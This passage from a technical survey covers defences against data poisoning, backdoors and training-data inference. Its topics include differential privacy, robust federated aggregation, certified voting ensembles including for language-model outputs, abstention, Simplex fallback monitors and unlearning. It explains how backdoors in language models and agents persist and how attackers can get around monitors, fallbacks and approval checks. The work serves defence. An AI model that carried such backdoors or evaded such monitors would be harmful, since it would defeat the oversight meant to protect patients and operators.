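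The training defences above have no proofs behind them, so a better attack can always overturn their results. Differential privacy provides a guarantee that holds against every attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. A training procedure M has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outcomes,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

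A small ε means training would probably have produced much the same model without the record. δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit set by ε fails, and is normally no larger than one divided by the number of records.

If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, no outcome can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with the record as without it. An attacker who starts with a 50% belief that a patient's record was in the data can reach at most 73%, and one who starts at 1% can reach only about 2.7%. The same limit applies to the likelihood ratio Λ in the membership test described earlier, so the ratio of 20 for the unusual X-ray in that example would require an ε of at least about 3. If ε is 8, the ratio can be almost 3,000, and the guarantee does very little to limit what an attacker can infer about membership.

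### Clipping, noise and the running total

The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary gradient training. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, set out the procedure:

1. Choose a random batch by including each training example with probability q.
2. Calculate a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
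3. Clip each gradient. If its length is greater than a limit C, scale it down to C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise with standard deviation Cσ to every number in the total.
5. Use the noisy total to update the parameters.
6. After T steps, calculate the total privacy loss, which is roughly ε ≈ q√(T·ln(1/δ))/σ.

Clipping limits how much any one example can affect a training step, and the added noise hides what effect remains. Without the limit, no fixed amount of noise would be enough, because an extreme example could have an arbitrarily large gradient.

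The small federated model from the previous section shows why clipping alone doesn't prevent inversion. Its client sent the gradients (6, 10) and 2, and the server divided the first two numbers by the third to recover the record (3, 5). The three numbers form a vector of length about 11.8. Clipping it to length 1 gives (0.51, 0.85) and 0.17, and the same division still recovers (3, 5). If noise with a standard deviation of 1 is then added to each number, the 0.17 could easily become −0.6 or 1.3, and the division no longer recovers the record. This fits what Shrikanth and colleagues found with their attack on shared gradients.

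The total in step 6 grows with the square root of the number of steps. Training four times as long therefore roughly doubles ε, unless the developer also doubles the noise. The formula is an approximation, and developers normally use more exact numerical methods.

### What private training proves about reconstruction

Reconstructing a record takes much more information than detecting its presence. If membership is not secret, as with users of a social network, a developer may only need to prevent reconstruction and can accept a larger ε.

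Hayes and colleagues begin with a bound that Balle and colleagues proved in 2022. It assumes an attacker who knows every other training record and sees the noisy gradient from every step. Let κ be the probability that this attacker would reconstruct the record well enough just by guessing, without any information from training. If every step uses the whole dataset, the probability of success is at most

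exp(−max{0, √ln(1/κ) − √(T/(2σ²))}²)

Suppose the attacker has 1,000 equally likely candidates for the missing record, so κ is 0.001. If training takes 100 steps and δ is one in a million, the two formulas give these values.

| Noise σ | Approximate ε | Highest possible chance of picking the right record |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.9 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 3.7 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 7.4 | 23% |
| 2.5 | 14.9 | 100% |

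An ε of 3.7 would by itself permit a likelihood ratio of about 40, which is weak protection for someone who wants to hide their membership. But the same training run limits the attacker to one correct identification in 40. This limit rises gradually as the noise decreases, and the developer can calculate the degradation curve before training, although at σ = 2.5 the bound no longer rules anything out.

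Hayes and colleagues derived a tighter bound and built an attack whose success rate closely matches it, so the bound cannot be tightened much further for this kind of attacker. They also found that training runs with the same ε and δ can have significantly different reconstruction rates, depending on the other settings. Reporting only ε and δ is therefore not enough to show how well a model resists reconstruction.

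The paper's experiments suggest that real attacks need a very large ε to succeed. Even an attack with access to the gradients only began to produce good reconstructions when ε was between 100 and 1,000 for handwritten digits and between 1,000 and 10,000 for CIFAR-10. An attack that used only the finished model failed at every reasonable privacy setting.

*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (2022) proves a minimum for the average squared error of a reconstruction, which Hayes and colleagues give as 1/(4(e^ε − 1)). With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an ε of 10, this minimum is about 0.00001. An error that small would allow a nearly perfect copy, so the minimum is far too weak to explain why attacks fail at that ε.

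In another respect, bounds of this type overstate protection. They apply to unbiased estimates, which in practice means an attacker who doesn't use outside knowledge such as what faces look like. The 2022 paper acknowledges that real attackers do use it. Under such a bound, the pixels that Torp and colleagues deleted count as perfectly protected because they never affected the model, yet the attack still produced recognisable faces.

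### The cost in accuracy

Hayes and colleagues say that training with a small ε usually makes models perform significantly worse. The loss can be severe. Jin and colleagues trained a face classifier with DP-SGD at several noise levels and ran the same label-only attack. At 97.3% accuracy, the attack succeeded 44% of the time. Adding enough noise to reduce that to 17% lowered accuracy to 61.7%. Majority voting held the attack to the same 17% success rate with 95.0% accuracy.

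That comparison favours voting as a defence against this particular attack, but it provides little evidence about differential privacy as a guarantee, because the values of ε ranged from 3.25 million to 115 million. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee has no quantitative meaning at such levels. A meaningful ε would require far more noise, which would probably reduce this classifier's accuracy even further.

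Medical models often need more noise because their datasets are small. By the approximation in step 6, with the same batch size and number of passes through the data, the noise needed for a given ε is proportional to 1/√n for n records. A model trained on 16,500 skin photographs, like the smallest image set in Knolle and colleagues' study, needs about eight times as much noise as one trained on a million. The loss of accuracy may also be uneven across patients. Unusual cases tend to have large gradients, so clipping reduces their influence most, and some of these patients are among those who most need an accurate diagnosis.

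In medicine, a less accurate model can injure patients. In their 2014 warfarin study, Fredrikson and colleagues simulated clinical trials of dosing formulas with differential privacy. Privacy settings strong enough to stop their inversion attack increased the simulated patients' risk of stroke, bleeding and death. The study used an older method on a few thousand patients, so its results don't show how much risk current techniques would add, but they are still a good reason to test a differentially private medical model on patient outcomes as well as average error.

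*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained entirely with differential privacy on the same mixture of data as Google's Gemma 2 models. Its developers called it the largest privately trained language model with openly available parameters. Llama 3.1 70B, which came out a year earlier with ordinary training, has 70 times as many parameters. Size does not measure accuracy, but the gap shows how far private pretraining was from the scale of leading models. The developers said they released VaultGemma mainly to speed up research.

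Using differential privacy only for fine-tuning is less demanding than using it for pretraining too. VaultGemma's developers warn that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security, because the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data and leaves the pretraining data at risk.

### Facts that more than one record reveals

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probability of any output to a factor of e^ε. When k records contain the same information, the limit rises to e^(kε). If ε is 1 and a phone number appears in ten documents, the factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee gives the number's owner almost no protection. A developer can treat everything from one person as a single record, but this requires more noise, and developers often can't tell which passages of web text concern the same person.

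The choice of record matters just as much for face classifiers. In the earlier example of a person with ten training photographs, if each photograph counts as a record, the guarantee limits what anyone can learn from the hospital photograph alone. It protects the person's general appearance much less. The classifier has to learn that appearance from all ten photographs to recognise the person, and a typical inversion attack reconstructs it.

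Differential privacy also doesn't hide facts about the whole population, and those facts accounted for most of what the warfarin attack gained over guessing. A private model that still predicts doses well will contain the same link between gene and dose. This may be why stopping the attack damaged the formula so badly.

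## Training methods whose guarantees weaken step by step

A few training methods have a proven limit on how much harm a given number of poisoned examples can do. This limit rises as the number grows, so an operator can work out part of the degradation curve in advance. The oldest proofs of this kind come from robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay accurate when some of the data are wrong.

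### Means, medians and the breakdown point

Suppose 99 sensors read 10 and one reads 1,000. The mean is 19.9 and the median is 10. If the faulty sensor read a million, the mean would be about 10,010 and the median would still be 10.

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of the data that an attacker must control to push the estimate as far as they like. For the mean of n readings it is 1/n, since one reading is enough. For the median it is about one half.

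Suppose the number classifier from earlier used medians instead of averages, with ten clean A examples between 0 and 4 and a B median of 8. Each poisoned point added to A would at first move its median only half a place along the sorted list of clean examples, so the damage would grow gradually. Nine poisoned points could raise A's median to 4 at most, and the boundary to 6. A tenth would give the attacker half of the A examples, and the boundary could then go anywhere.

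Medians work less well on a model's gradients, which may contain millions of numbers. Suppose the genuine values of each number follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker controls 1% of the records. By making every number in those records huge, the attacker moves each number's median by about 0.013. The overall distance from the true centre grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, so with a million numbers it reaches about 13.

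Statisticians had designed estimators, such as the Tukey median, that avoid this problem. But according to *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), robustness in high dimensions had long seemed to require impractical amounts of computation. In *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016), Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues found efficient methods whose worst-case error does not grow with the number of dimensions.

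One such method finds the direction in which the records vary most, as Tran and colleagues' spectral signatures do with a network's features. To move the average by 1, the attacker's 1% of records must lie about 100 away from the others, which raises the variance in that direction from 1 to about 100. The method removes the records furthest out and repeats the search until the variance looks normal. Even moving the average by 0.1 would roughly double the variance, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden can move it only slightly, whether the data have ten dimensions or a million. The method works only if we know how much clean data normally vary and have enough records to measure the variance in every direction.

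### Combining updates from untrusted clients

In federated learning, a single client can ruin the server's average by sending an enormous update. Researchers have proposed several replacements for the average. The trimmed mean, as *Meta Federated Learning* (2021) describes it, sorts the clients' values for each parameter, discards a fixed share at both ends and averages the rest. Krum keeps just one client's update, the one closest to its neighbours. With M clients and A expected attackers, it picks the update Δᵢ with the smallest value of

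Σ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖², summed over the M − A − 2 updates nearest to Δᵢ

If five clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and −100, the average is −19.2. Trimming one value from each end before averaging gives about 0.97, and Krum picks 1.0. Both rules require the operator to estimate the number of attackers beforehand, as *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) points out.

*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics under Benign and Adversarial* (2026) tested these rules with four clients. A backdoor succeeded 94.9% of the time with plain averaging, 49.8% with the trimmed mean or the median, and 6.4% with Krum. The trimmed mean and the median gave the same result because trimming one value from each end of four leaves the middle two, whose average is the median. Krum's proof requires at least 2f + 3 clients to withstand f attackers, or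 five for one attacker, so the proof doesn't cover this result. Against attacks meant only to make the model worse, Krum's results varied widely from run to run.

Attackers who cooperate can defeat all these rules by staying close to the average. In *A Little Is Enough* (2019), a few corrupted clients estimate the mean and spread of each parameter's updates, then report values slightly off the mean. Suppose there are a million parameters and honest updates have a standard deviation of 1 in each. Two honest updates are then about 1,414 apart, because each deviates from the mean independently. A malicious update that is 0.5 off the mean in every parameter is only about 1,118 from each honest one. Krum therefore tends to choose the malicious update, although its errors all serve the attacker. The trimmed mean doesn't remove it, because 0.5 is an ordinary deviation for any single parameter.

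Robust aggregation also assumes that honest clients have similar data. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) argues that this is false for federated learning, which is often meant to learn from clients who differ, and that robust aggregation rules make the shared model considerably worse. For example, updates from a hospital that treats a rare disease may resemble an attacker's. The paper also raises a privacy objection to Krum, which uses a single client's model as the new shared model. Others may be able to partly reconstruct that client's training data from it, so a defence against poisoning can make inversion easier.

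### A vote among separately trained models

The guarantees so far concern an average or a whole model. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, prove something about each individual answer. Their method, DPA, has three steps:

1. A hash function, a fixed calculation on the example itself, assigns every training example to one of k parts.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each part.
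3. For each input, the models vote, and the class with the most votes wins. If there is a tie, the class that comes first in a fixed order wins.

Adding or removing an example changes one part, and so at most one vote. The hash must depend only on the example, because if the developer assigned examples by their position in a file, one insertion near the top could shift all the others into different parts. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort each part and fix the random seeds.

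Suppose 50 models vote 34 to 16. Each poisoned example can move one vote from the leader to the runner-up, so nine can produce a tie at 25. If ties favour the leader, the answer survives any nine poisoned examples, and otherwise any eight. In general, an answer c with n_c votes survives

⌊(n_c − max(n_c′ + [c′ < c])) / 2⌋

changes, where the maximum is over all other classes c′, and [c′ < c] is 1 if c′ would win a tie and 0 if not. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the altered version may land in a different part. A certificate of nine therefore covers only four altered examples.

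The operator doesn't need clean data to calculate this number. If the vote on possibly poisoned data has a margin of nine changes, any clean dataset within nine changes would have given the same answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data.

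Levine and Feizi measure certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the vote classifies correctly and would provably still classify correctly after a given number of changes to the training set. Plotted against the number of changes, certified accuracy is a lower bound on the degradation curve. The median certified size in the table is the number of changes at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

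| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

The MNIST curve with 1,200 parts starts at 95.9% and falls to 50% at 448 changes, an average of about a tenth of a percentage point per poisoned image. It is at zero beyond 600 changes because no certificate can exceed half the number of parts. The CIFAR-10 curve with 50 parts falls faster, from 70.2% to 50% after nine changes, or more than two points per image.

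Real accuracy under attack may well be higher than the curve shows, because Levine and Feizi let the attacker choose a different set of poisoned examples for each test image. A real attacker has to use one set for all the test images.

The larger drawback is lower ordinary accuracy. The networks that Tran and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 after removing poison scored 92% to 93%, over 20 points more than the best vote in the table. Splitting the data into more parts allows larger certificates but leaves each model with fewer examples. With 1,000 parts, each CIFAR-10 model trains on about 50 pictures, and the vote is right less than half the time. Training takes little compute on these small datasets. According to the paper, 50 CIFAR-10 models take about 75 minutes in total on one graphics processor.

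### Getting more from the same data

Much less accuracy is lost if the attacker can change labels but not images, because all the models can then share features learned from the whole set of unlabelled images, and each uses only the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts, this version of DPA had 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a median certificate of 392 changed labels.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the number of poisoned examples a dataset of N examples can tolerate is roughly proportional to N/n, where n is the number of examples the best possible learner needs to classify an input correctly. Good features reduce n, so the same data can support a larger number of competent voters. If the conjecture is true, DPA with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and large improvements must come from learners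 that need fewer examples.

Later methods have made smaller gains by changing how the votes count. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example in several models and accounts for the overlap in its proof. *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round between the two leading classes. If 50 models give 20 votes to "dog", 15 to "cat" and 15 to other animals, the run-off also counts whether the last 15 models prefer "dog" or "cat". If 12 of them prefer "dog", its lead grows from 5 votes to 14. The certificate has to cover attacks that change the second-round result and attacks that change which classes reach that round. Adding the run-off to Finite Aggregation raised certified accuracy by up to 4.79% on MNIST and 4.73% on CIFAR-10. In some cases, DPA with a run-off beat Finite Aggregation using about one thirty-second of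 the training compute.

All these proofs assume that a single poisoned example can make a model vote however the attacker wants. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption for attacks on labels and calculate how many flipped labels each model can withstand. On CIFAR-10, they certified a median of 219 flips with the training data split into 10 parts and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, they certified 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. In several tests, a single model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than a vote.

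These results cast doubt on the idea that a strong guarantee needs hundreds of models, although the 219 is below the 392 that Levine and Feizi had already certified with 1,000 parts and a different type of model. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, but it becomes more accurate for real networks as they get wider.

### Differential privacy as a limit on poisoning

The proof behind differential privacy also holds when a record comes from an attacker. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) shows that k poisoned records can multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most e^(kε), the same factor that weakened the protection of a repeated phone number. For ten records, lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 reduces this factor from about 22,000 to about 2.7.

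Suppose training on clean data has a 1% chance of producing a model that misreads a particular scan. If ε is 0.1, ten poisoned records can raise this chance to at most 2.7%, twenty to 7.4%, thirty to 20% and forty to 55%. An attacker who wants a 50% chance of causing the error must poison at least forty records. If ε is 1, four might be enough.

The guarantee weakens faster if it includes the allowance δ. According to *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022), δ grows by a factor of (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) for k records. If ε is 1 and δ is one in a million, the allowance is about 1.3% for ten records and more than 100% for 15, at which point the guarantee no longer limits anything.

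Ma and colleagues also attacked simple private models to see how much of this theoretical damage they could cause. On 317 artificial data points, altering ten had little effect, but the attacks grew stronger as the number rose from 20 to 100. On a dataset of 1,598 wines, altering 100 pushed the predicted quality of a very poor wine towards the top of the scale. The attacks did less harm than the bound allowed, either because the bound doesn't account for how a particular model learns or because a better attack exists. Developers can't tell which from these experiments, so they can't rely on the gap as a safety margin.

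Private training may also weaken poisoning attacks in a way the bound doesn't capture. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) cites experiments in which poisoned examples produced unusually large gradients in unusual directions. The clipping and noise in DP-SGD reduce both differences.

A backdoor attacker changes both the training data and the input, and recent work certifies models against both changes together. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential* (2026) combines DPA or DP-SGD with random noise on the input to prove that an answer stays the same if the attacker changes up to R training examples and the input by up to a distance ρ. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, set separate limits on the number of poisoned examples, the change to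 their features, the change to their labels and the change to the input. An operator can then see how many poisoned examples the model tolerates for each size of trigger.

### Certificates for generated text

A certificate for a classifier covers one answer from a short list. A language model chooses thousands of tokens in sequence, and changing one can change all those after it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) handle this by having separately fine-tuned models vote on each token before any of them continues. They certify stability, which means that poison can't change the text at all, and validity, which means that it can't produce a particular harmful text.

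Validity is easier to guarantee. Suppose 20 models give 12 votes to one token, 6 to a harmless alternative and 2 to a harmful token. An attacker must change three votes to tie the harmless alternative with the leading token, but five to tie the harmful one. The paper's algorithm finds the minimum number of changed votes even when the attacker has to take votes from several leading tokens.

In the largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of software-tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different tool. Voting among the copies gave the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. The certificate guarantees only that the answer won't change, so it can protect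 a wrong answer too.

The vote took 150 seconds to answer one request on a single graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running the models in parallel would shorten the wait but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the vote about six times faster, because the models could share the earlier layers' computation. With this change, the median certificate fell to 163 examples and accuracy fell to 54%.

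A second experiment used preference training, with 20 parts. The table shows results for OLMo-1B, another small open model. It gives the share of prompts with a guarantee for the first token of the reply, which often determines whether a model refuses a request.

| Poisoned examples | Token can't change, plain vote | Token can't change, run-off | Token can't become the harmful one, plain vote |
|---|---|---|---|
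| 1 | 94.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 83.2% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 5 | 70.2% | 96.3% | 99.1% |
| 7 | 58.5% | 85.5% | 82.6% |
| 9 | 45.5% | 62.0% | 54.8% |

The decline is gradual, although over a very small range of doses. Guarantees for longer text run out at smaller doses. With the run-off, the average length of text that poison couldn't change fell from 8.1 tokens with one poisoned example to 0.8 with nine.

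Ghitu and Wicker also tried an existing attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than any of their certificates covers. In the worst case for OLMo-1B, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% against the vote. One possible reason is that each of the 20 models was trained on only a twentieth of the poisoned examples. The attack wasn't designed to defeat a vote, so an attack designed to do so might do more damage.

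### Certified sizes and realistic doses

The median of 249 examples is close to the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but those documents were in the pretraining data, and Ghitu and Wicker's guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. Their 500 models all start from the same pretrained model, so if it has a backdoor, they may all inherit it and vote the same way. Even within the fine-tuning data, a contributor who supplied 1% of the examples could poison 500 of them, about twice the certified median.

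To certify an answer against 250 poisoned pretraining documents, a developer would need to pretrain at least 500 separate models. Splitting the 260 billion tokens of Souly and colleagues' largest training set among 500 models would give each one 520 million tokens. At their ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is the right amount for a model with 26 million parameters, 500 times smaller than the one they trained on the full set. Differential privacy would be no easier, because limiting 250 documents to a tenfold change in any probability would require an ε of about 0.009.

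Much of this drawback comes from assuming that one document can compromise a whole model. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. If every attack needed more than 100 documents per model, an attacker facing five models would need more than 300 to compromise three of them, and each model could train on a fifth of the data. But the figure of 100 comes from experiments with one simple backdoor, so it would give developers an estimate rather than a certificate.

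## Abstention, fallback and recovery after deployment

A scan before release can miss a backdoor, and even a certified vote tolerates only a limited number of poisoned examples, so operators have to plan for a poisoned model already in use. They can let the system decline to answer, hand control to a simpler system, restrict what the model can do, or repair or replace the model. Most of these measures depend on noticing a sign of trouble, and an attacker who knows the sign can avoid it or produce it on purpose.

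### Answering only above a threshold

Imagine a hospital whose emergency department receives 1,000 patients a week. A model reads each patient's intake form and rates the case as urgent or able to wait, with a confidence score. If the confidence is below a threshold τ, the model abstains and a nurse decides. Two numbers describe how well this works:

coverage(τ) = cases answered / all cases

risk(τ) = wrong answers / cases answered

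Raising the threshold usually lowers both.

| Threshold τ | Cases answered | Wrong answers | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 60 | 100% | 6.0% |
| 0.8 | 900 | 32 | 90% | 3.6% |
| 0.9 | 800 | 16 | 80% | 2.0% |
| 0.99 | 500 | 4 | 50% | 0.8% |

Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) traces the theory to a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener. An operator can set a maximum risk and answer as many cases as possible within it, or set a minimum coverage and minimize the risk. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) treats these as separate problems. A hospital with few nurses may have to set a minimum coverage first.

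*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) shows how to use a sample of labelled cases to choose an abstention rule that keeps the risk below a target with high probability. The guarantee applies to new cases from the same population as the sample, so it does not cover cases that contain an attacker's trigger if no case in the sample does.

Backdoored answers also need not be uncertain, because training makes a model confident about poisoned examples just as it does about clean ones. Gu and colleagues' network had 95% confidence when it misread the stop sign with the Post-it note, so a threshold of 0.9 would have let the answer through. Abstention therefore mainly catches backdoors that the model has learned badly.

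An attacker can also force a model to abstain. Poisoned examples with contradictory labels, or small changes to the inputs, can lower the model's confidence in ordinary cases. If the hospital keeps its threshold at 0.9, many more patients go to the nurses and the queue grows, which amounts to a denial-of-service attack. If the hospital lowers the threshold to shorten the queue, the model answers cases it should have left to a nurse. A jump in abstentions is at least easy to notice, whereas a backdoor that produces confident wrong answers hardly changes the number of abstentions.

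### A simple controller behind a complex one

In a 2001 article in IEEE Software, Lui Sha proposed "using simplicity to control complexity" and questioned the common belief that building software in several different ways makes a system robust. The Simplex architecture applies his idea to machines. A complex controller, which nobody can fully verify, normally runs the machine. A monitor watches the machine's state and switches to a simple controller before the situation becomes unsafe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the standard design, in which engineers verify the simple controller, the monitor's decision rule and the switch.

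Suppose a neural network steers a delivery vehicle at 10 metres per second. The brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. If switching from the network to the brakes takes 0.2 seconds, the vehicle travels another 2 metres first. The monitor must therefore start the switch while an obstacle is still at least 12 metres away.

This rule works whether the network fails because of poisoning, fog or bad training. A Simplex monitor checks the vehicle's position and speed, so it can also catch a part that keeps sending well-formed but dangerous commands, which Shelton and Koopman's fallbacks for lifts cannot.

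Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested the design on a small rover and on an inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor must keep upright. For the pendulum, they calculated a set of states from which the simple controller is sure to rebalance the pole, and the monitor switches to that controller before the pole leaves the set. Some systems are too complicated for such a calculation, so for the rover they set a safety envelope, which can limit speed and distance from obstacles. In both systems, the fallback prevented faults caused by the neural networks.

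They also ran the neural networks and the safety functions in two isolated parts of the same computer, so an attacker who breaks into the part with the networks can't easily tamper with the monitor.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, used checks while the system runs so that the backup doesn't have to be simple enough to verify in advance. In one case study, neural networks provably avoided collisions between F-16 aircraft, even though they occasionally gave unsafe commands.

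An attacker can get around a Simplex monitor by causing harm within the limits it enforces. A poisoned delivery vehicle could take every parcel to the wrong address without going too fast or hitting anything. An attacker who can fool the monitor's sensors could make them detect obstacles that aren't there, so that the vehicle keeps stopping.

Returning control to the neural network is also difficult. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) explains that in the traditional design, the simple controller stays in charge permanently once it has taken over. The paper proposes a version that can return control to the network and retrain it after an unsafe command. This makes sense if the command was an ordinary error. But a network with a backdoor behaves normally again as soon as the trigger disappears, so good behaviour after a failure is weak evidence that it is safe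 to switch back. Retraining on failures could also let an attacker who knows how to provoke them influence the new training data.

### Text and diagnosis have no braking distance

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching logic the key challenge in a Simplex system, because designers must clearly separate safe states from unsafe ones. For a vehicle, they can often do this with a few measurements, and stopping is usually safe.

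No such measurement can show whether a paragraph of medical advice is true. Checking the advice may take as much knowledge as writing it. A wrong diagnosis can look just like a right one until the patient gets worse, perhaps weeks later. Doing nothing isn't a safe default for someone who needs treatment.

Parts of these tasks do have checkable limits. For example, a monitor could reject any warfarin dose above a fixed maximum. But patients need such different doses that a maximum high enough for all of them would still allow a dangerous overdose for some.

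### Limits on what a model can do

Containment means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is compromised. Hu and colleagues' backdoor, for example, depends on the agent downloading a script from the attacker's website. If the operating system lets the agent connect only to a short list of approved sites, the download fails even when the trigger works. The operating system has to enforce the list, because an instruction in the agent's prompt would leave the decision to the poisoned model.

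Separate data stores limit how much a compromised model can leak. A hospital assistant with access to one ward could open perhaps 30 patient records, while one with access to the whole hospital could open perhaps 500,000. Separate stores don't protect text the model has memorised from its training data.

For actions that are hard to undo, such as discharging a patient, the system can require a person's approval. This check depends on the person noticing that something is wrong, and an attacker can make that harder by making a harmful request look routine or hiding it among many harmless ones. A nurse who has to approve 200 requests in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each, even with no other work. Approval therefore works best for rare and serious actions.

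These limits cap the degradation curve, because harm stops growing once the attacker has used every permission the model has. They also make the model less useful, and they can't prevent harm through actions the model needs to take. For example, a triage model must be able to tell some patients to wait, so limiting its permissions can't stop an attacker from making it tell an urgent patient to wait.

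### Going back or starting again

The quickest way to recover is to roll back to an earlier version of the model. This works only if that version was trained before the poisoned data arrived, so the operator needs to know when that was. This is one reason to keep provenance records. If the poison was in the pretraining data, every later version may contain the backdoor. An attacker can also wait to use a backdoor until the operator has deleted all the clean backups.

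The same problem can affect automatic recovery. In Nesti and colleagues' computer, the software that isolates the two parts can shut down a part that behaves abnormally and restore a trusted backup. This removes malicious software, but if the backup contains the same poisoned parameters, it also restores the backdoor.

If a developer finds every poisoned example, retraining from scratch without them removes their influence completely. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments in which attackers had manipulated 1% of the training data and retraining failed to remove the harm even when the developer knew 80% of the manipulated examples. Yet Tran and colleagues nearly eliminated a backdoor by removing 77% of the poisoned images. A developer can't know in advance how thorough the search for poisoned examples has to be.

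### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain examples, without retraining it from scratch. Much of the interest comes from privacy law, which can give people the right to have their data deleted. Developers could also use it to remove the effects of poisoned examples.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods under favourable conditions. Each method was given a complete list of the poisoned examples and could use up to 10% of the computation of the original training. The tests used an 18-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10 and the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive.

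One of their attacks was meant to lower the image network's overall accuracy. The table shows results for 1,250 poisoned images, or 2.5% of the training data, with the largest computing budget.

| Treatment | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.2% |
| Continued training on the clean data | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains the model with a "teacher" model | 84.2% |
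| Continued training of the last layers only | 63.8% |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent, which reverses training on the poison | 10.0% |

Continued training on clean data recovered about 17 of the 20 accuracy points lost to the attack, so "fails" is a harsh word for this result. The last three methods left the network less accurate than it was after the poisoning, and gradient ascent reduced its accuracy to the level of random guessing.

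But continued training usually failed against attacks that are harder to notice. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested gradient matching, a targeted attack from Geiping and colleagues, on the image network, and a backdoor with a trigger word on GPT-2. After continued training, overall accuracy was close to that of a retrained model, but the attacks typically still worked. Gradient ascent weakened the targeted attack on the image network but not the backdoor in GPT-2. None of the eight methods matched retraining across all the attacks.

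The researchers also devised a test for traces of deleted data. They added faint random noise ξ to some training images, kept a record of it, and asked each method to unlearn those images. They then calculated, for each image,

I = (g · ξ) / (s‖g‖)

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the original image, and s is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model has kept no trace of the noise, I averages zero. If it has kept a trace, the average tends to be higher. A standard membership inference test had suggested that most of the methods worked well, but this test still found traces of the noise after unlearning. A hospital that had only run the standard test could wrongly conclude that the data were gone.

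Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. Poisoned examples change the parameters more than the same number of ordinary examples do, so undoing the change takes more steps than the budget allows. The change may also be in a direction that clean data don't affect.

The linear model from the federated learning example shows how this can happen. Suppose its second input number is the trigger and is zero in all clean data. Each weight's gradient is proportional to its input number, so the second weight's gradient is zero on every clean example, and clean training never changes that weight. The researchers' evidence for both explanations comes from similarly simple models, and the explanations may not fit deep networks as well.

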